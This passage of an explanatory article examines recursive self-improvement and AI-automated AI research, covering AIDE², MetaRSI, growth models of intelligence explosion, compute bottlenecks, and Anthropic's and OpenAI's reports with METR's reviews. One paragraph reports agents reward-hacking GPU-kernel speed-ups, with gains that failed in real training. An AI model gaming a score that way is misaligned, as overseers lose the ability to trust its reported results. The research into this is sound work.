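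The outer agent also redesigned the research agent's memory. The first version put its entire history into every prompt, so prompts kept growing. The final version uses a short summary of the starting program and recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have bugs, it also includes as many as three recurring error messages to avoid repeating those mistakes. On two of the benchmarks, the typical prompt became about 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts.

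One of the changes was a rule meant to stop the agent from picking a solution with a lucky score, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that the rule had never altered a choice. They also could not tell which of the final agent's many parts were responsible for its results.

The highest of nearly 100 noisy grades is likely to be a lucky one, so 0.778 probably overstates the final agent's ability. Results on tasks that had not influenced the rewrites are more reliable. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four kinds of these: programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and a weather-forecasting program. The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, but the agent from step 47 did better than the final one on the machine learning competitions and the weather program.

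Although no task in the search had involved weather or physics, both the step-47 agent and the final agent found the same kind of improvement to the weather program's numerical methods in all three runs. The first research agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable one at most once.

The final agent was also less prone to reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up GPU kernels, then checked whether the gains held up when the kernels ran inside real training programs. The first agent reward-hacked in 55% of 38 cases, and the final one in 32%. Weco's agent did so in 39%, only about three cases more than the final agent. AIDE² never rewarded honest behaviour on this kind of task, but it graded agents on data they couldn't see, which may have favoured habits that also discourage cheating.

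Srikanth and colleagues call this process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. It isn't recursive yet under Liu and colleagues' stricter definition, because only the research agent X changed. The improver I, the outer agent that did the editing, stayed the same for all eight days. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

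### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues did test the missing step. In their "ignition test", the agent discovered at step 47 replaced Weco's agent in the outer loop and rewrote research agents, starting with a copy of itself. In the comparison runs, Weco's agent did the rewriting, starting with the same copy. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps.

AIDE²'s agents had a better chance of passing such a test than agents in most systems, because the inner and outer jobs are very similar. Both involve editing code to raise a score, and some of the inner tasks involved improving other agents' harnesses. If practice on tasks can make an agent better at improving agents, it should do so here.

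The discovered agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the original improver's at 0.782. The discovered agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, while the original's took about 40. This difference may be due to chance, because one lucky run can make an average of three rise early, and results varied widely among each agent's runs. If it is real, the discovered agent could do the same work in half as many steps, which would matter a great deal for acceleration. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

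The two improvers may not be equally good, even though their final grades were nearly equal. Both may have been approaching the best grade that Gemini 3 Flash can get on these tasks with any harness, in which case a better improver would reach that grade sooner but score no higher. Weco's agent was also a strong opponent, built over two years of human work, and matching it would be impressive for an agent that a machine developed in a few days. The ignition test did not include a comparison with the simple agent that started the search, which would show more directly whether the discovered line had become better at improving agents.

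### A better improver whose gains still shrink

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference between improvers. Its system, MetaRSI-v1, can improve an AI system by creating training data from that system's own attempts, editing its harness or training the model further. A scheduler decides which method to use next and how to allocate the budget, and it can have the instructions for each method rewritten. After each round, which the paper calls a term, another agent rewrites the scheduler's instructions. One fairly small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all the roles, so no stronger model does the diagnosing.

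The main test is close to the comparison of improvers that the first section called for. After one term, Tan and colleagues made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget and held-out tests. Averaged over five runs and four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics, the original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver was ahead on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

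Both versions then continued for a total of five terms:

| | Scheduler never rewritten | Scheduler rewritten after each term |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Points gained in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| Terms needed to gain 20 points | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Changes to methods still in use a term later | 38% | 68% |

The last row is perhaps the most relevant to recursion. Both versions could change the instructions for their three methods, and those instructions are part of the improver. With a revised scheduler, more of these changes survived into the next term, so a better improver seems to have made more lasting changes to other parts of itself.

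Tan and colleagues budgeted separately for the resources used to rewrite the scheduler, so the revised improver's lead may not account for everything used to produce it. They also didn't test a version in which the scheduler was rewritten only once, so the first rewrite may have provided most of the benefit. And the agent that rewrites the scheduler never changes, so the recursion stops at the scheduler.

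Even the better improver slowed down, gaining its first ten points in less than one term and its next ten in about a term and a half. It still had room to improve on the tests, since its average score after five terms was only about 66 out of 100. Tan and colleagues offer the explanation that "an amplifier is not a source", meaning that their three methods draw out and rearrange abilities the model already has but can't supply knowledge it lacks unless that knowledge comes from outside.

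Stronger models followed the same pattern. Tan and colleagues had six leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, improve their own harnesses for three terms on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the set of command-line tasks. The average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points in successive terms. The gains shrank faster than the room left for improvement. The models eliminated about 37% of the remaining failures in the first term, 22% in the second and 12% in the third.

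### Who wrote the rules for improvement

In a population of self-editing agents, the most important coordination rule determines which agent to edit next. The greedy version of the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much harm a poor rule can do, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine shows that a better one can reduce the computing needed. In both systems, people wrote the rule and the agents could not change it. The same was true of the main experiments in *Hyperagents*. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit this rule, and considered the approach feasible.

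AIDE² illustrates what a system can miss when it cannot apply its discoveries to itself. Its outer agent found that research agents do better if they keep developing several approaches instead of always building on the best one. But the outer loop itself kept editing the best agent so far, because people had fixed that rule. The discovery might have helped the outer loop too, but the system had no way to try it.

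MetaRSI-v1 comes closest to improving its own coordination. In the first term, with the same budget, using the three methods in a random order gained 4.5 points on average, a fixed order chosen by people gained 7.3, and an order chosen by the scheduler gained 10.9. Rewriting the scheduler then improved its choices. Tan and colleagues estimated in hindsight what the best possible order would have gained, and the shortfall was 16.5% with the original scheduler and 8.2% with the revised ones. The revised improver's lead probably comes from better rules for dividing up the work, since both versions of the improver could change their methods but only the revised one could change its scheduler.

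That supports premise 3, but the scheduler coordinates three procedures that run on one model. It doesn't have to decide which agent to trust, which discoveries to share or when an agent should stop copying its peers, which are the decisions agents handled badly in the experiments on sharing. Meta-Team's agents revised some rules for such decisions, but never their procedure for revising them. There is now fairly good evidence that an improver can get better, at least when the original is weak or its mistakes are easy to measure. No experiment here has shown a team of agents rewriting its rules for sharing and then becoming better at rewriting them, and none of these systems has shown acceleration.

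## When repeated gains speed up and when they fade

In MetaRSI-v1 the improver got better, but its gains still shrank. Premise 4 is that gains can instead grow, outpacing both the rising difficulty of finding more of them and the limits on computing power. I. J. Good thought this would happen once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that it may not, because ideas may still get harder to find even for better machines. Economists have a simple equation for how these effects combine.

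### The growth model

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents of the same ability. Let E be research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from this equation for how fast S rises:

dS/dt = S^(1−b) × E^a

The exponent a measures how much progress extra effort buys. If a is 1, twice as many agents make twice as much progress. If a is 0.7, they make only 1.62 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S makes its role easier to see:

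growth rate of S = E^a / S^b

If b is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time S doubles. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the two effects "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software runs more agents on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(a−b)

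where c is a constant. If a is larger than b, each rise in S raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates. If a is smaller than b, progress continues but keeps slowing. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = a/b, so growth accelerates only if r exceeds 1.

Take b = 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of S takes 0.87 of the time of the last one. At r = 0.7, it takes 1.23 times as long. These differences soon add up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones go like this:

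| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 27.6 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The equation may describe a long stretch of progress well but fail before the number of doublings becomes infinite.

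### What better coordination can change

If a group has a = 0.7 and b = 0.8, its r is 0.875, and each doubling of S takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

Suppose a new coordination rule lets ten agents do the work of thirteen. This raises effort by 30% and the growth rate by 20%, so a doubling that would have taken 12 months takes 10. The next three doublings still get longer, taking 10.7, 11.5 and 12.3 months, because the rule changes c but not a or b. Even a hundredfold gain of this kind would not stop growth from slowing, though it would slow from a much higher rate.

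A different rule might reduce the loss from working in parallel. If agents get better at avoiding duplicate work, doubling their number might multiply progress by 1.87 instead of 1.62. That raises a to 0.9 and r to 1.125. After a 12-month doubling, the next three take 11.2, 10.4 and 9.7 months, so the group now accelerates.

A series of one-off gains can have the same effect if the gains keep coming without shrinking. If every doubling of S brought a new rule worth another 20% of effort, the group would behave as if a were 0.88, which is enough for acceleration. But if each rule were worth half as much as the last, the total gain would be limited, and the group would eventually slow down again. None of the self-editing systems described so far has produced gains that stayed the same size over many rounds.

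Most coordination experiments can't show which kind of gain they found, because they test teams of one size. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. That would show the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change it.

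Trammell also thinks the standard equation is wrong about very large teams, because it implies that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing and testing. He proposes that useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If a company can use only 1,000 agents at once, adding 10,000 more won't help until it finds a better way to organise them.

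Communication is one reason for such a ceiling. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, under which communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form 499,500. A shared memory removes much of the need for direct messages, but each agent still has to find the information it needs there.

Replacing people with agents could raise the ceiling a lot at once. New agents start with the same weights, and they can share code and logs without years of training. But at present they think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

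After the jump, the pace of progress depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the second Fermat project, people raised the ceiling by giving each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine. To sustain its own acceleration, a group of agents would have to keep finding such improvements itself.

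### How large r is

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which Chan and colleagues cite, found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress. That is strong evidence that b is above zero, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1. Human researchers take decades to train, whereas the supply of automated ones would grow as fast as the software that runs them improves.

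If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. The hard part is measuring effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first used the number of published papers as a stand-in. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The whole 90% range was above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. It was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

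Their second method used OpenAI's own growth after late 2022. The company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. That puts r at about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates based on papers, which gave 1.40 for a and 1.01 for b. At these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

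That forecast depends on the individual values of a and b as well as on r, and Ho and Whitfill think the data are too poor to estimate a and b separately. They also consider values of a above 1 unrealistic, since doubling the number of researchers would then more than double progress. If a is 1 and r stays the same, b is 0.72, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The separate values matter even more for coordination. If a can't exceed 1 and b really is 1.01, agents that wasted no effort would still fall just short of acceleration. If b is 0.72, raising a from 0.70 to 0.75 would be enough to reach it.

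The estimates may also be biased. Chan and colleagues note that they come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the estimates have this bias, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, including better harnesses, so they could miss the kind of gain that coordination produces.

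OpenAI has also benefited from outside research, which a measure of its own effort omits. If academic effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r. But a closed group of agents couldn't count on similar help from outside.

People disagreed about this before anyone had estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made the central question the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much a mind improves when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson had argued that progress comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest. A field-wide r above 1 would support Yudkowsky on the returns, but it would not refute Hanson's claim that a single project is unlikely to capture most of them.

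Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI research is fully automated. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These estimates rest heavily on judgement, but they illustrate how growth can accelerate and still reach its limits fairly soon.

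This all assumes that AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues asked how close current systems are to that, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. They took r to be 1 because software and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, effort would have to double over the same 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point.

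Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual rise is 9% per point. They took a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises effort by only about 48%.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But an average since early 2025 doesn't show any recent rise, and later points have probably been worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

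### Whether computing power sets the limit

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If more thinking can't replace more experiments, a growing population of agents will end up waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace computing in AI research. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and growth accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits growth. Growth could then accelerate only if b were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

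Two versions of the model gave opposite results. When research depended on the total amount of computing, σ was 2.58. When it depended on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing became much cheaper, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as we would expect if it could replace labour. Experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive because those models grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which would make sense if they couldn't do without such experiments.

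The second version seems closer to how frontier research works, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

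In the middle case, where σ equals 1, a shortage of chips slows progress without stopping it. If computing has two-thirds of the weight, r falls to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and growth fades. This seriously weakens the case for an explosion driven by software alone.

Agents might get around a limited supply of chips by learning more from each one. If they could predict how a change would work in a frontier model from an experiment a tenth as large, they could run ten times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but it's unclear whether this will keep working as models grow. Shared memory also saves experiments by preventing duplicates, but the savings can't grow once a group has eliminated them all.

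Even a firm limit may leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, works through a case where σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, which is about a month of today's progress every day. By the test of r, that process still fades.

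Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models and expect it to be slower than the loop through software. The revenue loop could sustain acceleration even if better coordination could not.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

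1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) uses the case where f is 40% and s is 90. In a ten-day research project with four days of coding and analysis and six days of waiting for training runs, agents would cut the four days to about an hour. The project would still take just over six days, so it would be only 1.65 times faster. Infinitely fast agents or a perfectly coordinated team of a thousand would raise that to 1.67.

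The weakness of this argument is that it holds f fixed. If coding and analysis took almost no time, researchers would plan experiments differently and might need fewer. AI may also learn to do tasks that now need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a growth model. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI work, while greater capability also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If people do 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 10 times. Efficiency gains cannot raise that limit, but cutting the human share to 5% would raise it to 20 times.

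Better coordination can make a team more efficient, for example through a rule that prevents duplicate work. It can also give the team something closer to a new capability. Teams of five, for instance, usually finished a game on which isolated agents failed 64 times. Gains in capability matter more when human work is the bottleneck.

Agents may also improve one part of the software very quickly and leave the rest behind. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". For example, if the code that runs on a chip already uses half the chip's capacity, agents can make it at most twice as fast. After that, progress depends on whatever the agents are worse at improving.

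### How long each round takes

Any improvement has to go through design and testing, and often a training run, before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. In a toy model from 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling in speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because each round is shorter than the last. If rounds have a minimum length, progress can still outpace any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a particular date, however large the gain in each round.

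Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Changes to a harness are much quicker. AIDE²'s outer agent proposed a rewrite about every two hours, so it could repeat its loop more than a thousand times during one training run. This speed is the best reason to think coordination could matter for acceleration even if each gain is small. But a fast loop also uses up the available gains quickly, and the agents may then have to wait for a better model.

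## What AI companies report about AI doing AI research

Premise 5 is that groups of agents make compounding gains in real AI research, as well as in small tests with quick and clean scores. The most advanced AI research happens inside companies, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of it their agents do. Some of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code. Others measure how often agents finish a task, and a few are estimates of how much faster research is going. Activity is the easiest to count, but it can grow enormously without research speeding up much.

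### How busy the agents are

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production software. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. This is a conservative count, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and other automated tools produced some of the rest. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

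OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

Newer figures from both companies soon appeared. Anthropic's were in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). OpenAI's came out in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI summarises the main results in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

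| Measure of activity in 2026 | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of Anthropic's code | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (September) |
| Code per Anthropic engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times (April to June) | Over 45 times (July to September) |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| Agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (October) |

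If both Anthropic documents count code the same way, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. Engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive in three months, so either the counting method changed or agents were writing a lot of code that added little. Even in June, Anthropic thought the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, though Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculated that it still implied each researcher's output had more than doubled. The rise from 80% to 90% may also partly reflect a change in what was counted, since Anthropic's leaders already estimated 90% in June when they included scripts and experimental code.

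OpenAI's agent-workdays count agents' running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding a real improvement. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output for every day that people work.

Spending has the same weakness. The growth reported in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits the rise in spending from $600 to $2,400 in about two months. This growth shows that researchers find agents worth using, or at least that their employer lets them use agents heavily. Among researchers who run experiments, the number per person also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too.

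*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a more careful measure of how much of Anthropic's research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carry out each kind of task. A separate Claude used a scale from the research group Epoch AI to rate each kind from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Tasks that take up more human working time count for more.

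By August, Claude led 26% of this work, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

If Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.35 times. Supervision takes time, which lowers that figure, but Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which raises it. The ratings may also be too generous, because one copy of Claude was rating what other copies can do.

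### How often agents finish what people give them

Between March and October, the share of tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates vary widely by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

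Between March and October, researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, and that alone can raise the average success rate. Suppose agents worked only on monitoring and serving code, and their success rate on each stayed at the figure above. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Some shift toward tasks that agents do well is likely, because people learn what agents are good at. It seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since models also got much better over those months.

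OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier sorted the sessions, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted sessions probably include many of the open-ended questions that make research hard, so the published rates cover the more clear-cut part of the work.

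Anthropic reports better results, but on a different measure. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged each session and counted it as a success only if the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

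Anthropic also gives every new model a test much like the ten agents' job. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

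The task stayed the same, so the progress between models is real. The number 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training. On Karpathy's nanochat, an agent's 20 successful changes cut training time by only about 11%, presumably because its code had less room for improvement.

Choosing the next step is closer to the judgement that research needs. Anthropic looked through real sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

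The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's proposals about 42% of the time overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but it amounts to only about 17 of the 129 moments.

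### How much faster research is going

Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher produces in a given time. Research speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. A company can have a large researcher uplift but a modest research speedup if a shortage of chips delays its experiments.

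The best-known estimate of uplift comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff reported a productivity gain of 50%, or an uplift of 1.5 times. Anthropic considers the fourfold figure plausible but expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

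People can also do tasks much faster without producing much more of value. In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because AI leads people to do extra tasks that it handles quickly but that weren't worth doing before. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have had someone spend four years on them, so it didn't gain four years of research. The fourfold question was meant to avoid this problem by covering only projects that people would have worked on anyway.

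For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. This implies an uplift of about 1.7, since six people with agents would be worth as much as ten without them. That is far below the other survey's figure of four, although the two surveys asked different questions and covered different companies and months. The gap may also exist because people exaggerate their own speed more readily than they agree to give up colleagues.

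In April, Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, that the research speedup was well short of a doubling. It estimated that a doubling would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that an uplift of about 5x would be enough and that 40x would give much more than a doubling.

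The middle case of the growth model gives computing a weight of two-thirds and labour a weight of one-third. With those weights, an uplift of four gives a speedup of about 1.6, and a doubling requires an uplift of eight. The survey result and the estimate of "well short of a doubling" can therefore both be right, but the tenfold larger uplift that Anthropic says is needed looks far too high. If Redwood Research's lower threshold is correct, an uplift of four would give a speedup close to two.

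In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said the speedup from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speedup might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version.

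METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside measurement of research progress at one of these companies. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

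The 1.9 figure includes every cause of faster progress. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, so real research could have accelerated by less.

### What METR's reviewers thought of the evidence

METR had earlier reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, coarse answer options and framing that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

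The review's more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered whether the model could fully automate research, but a model can speed research up a great deal before then. METR based its reassuring conclusion largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR disagreed more mildly with the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after its November assessment, saying that Anthropic appears to have already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential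 RSI in 2027*, 2026).

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the researchers who saw that evidence thought much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the public record depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Companies choose what to measure and when to publish it, and they may prefer impressive figures when raising money or figures just below a threshold when facing regulation.

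### The work that people keep

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens with a scheme that Epoch AI developed for AI research, which has six phases:

- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering plans
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and hardware
- analysing results
- communicating findings and decisions

In January 2026, agents used most of their tokens on research and infrastructure code. By August they were using more tokens on every kind of work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of their output. Token use probably understates the importance of planning, because deciding to drop a line of research takes very few tokens. But OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release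 a system.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the main stage of a model's training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If agents can regularly contribute ideas as good as those pretraining insights, they may soon take over the work of coming up with ideas.

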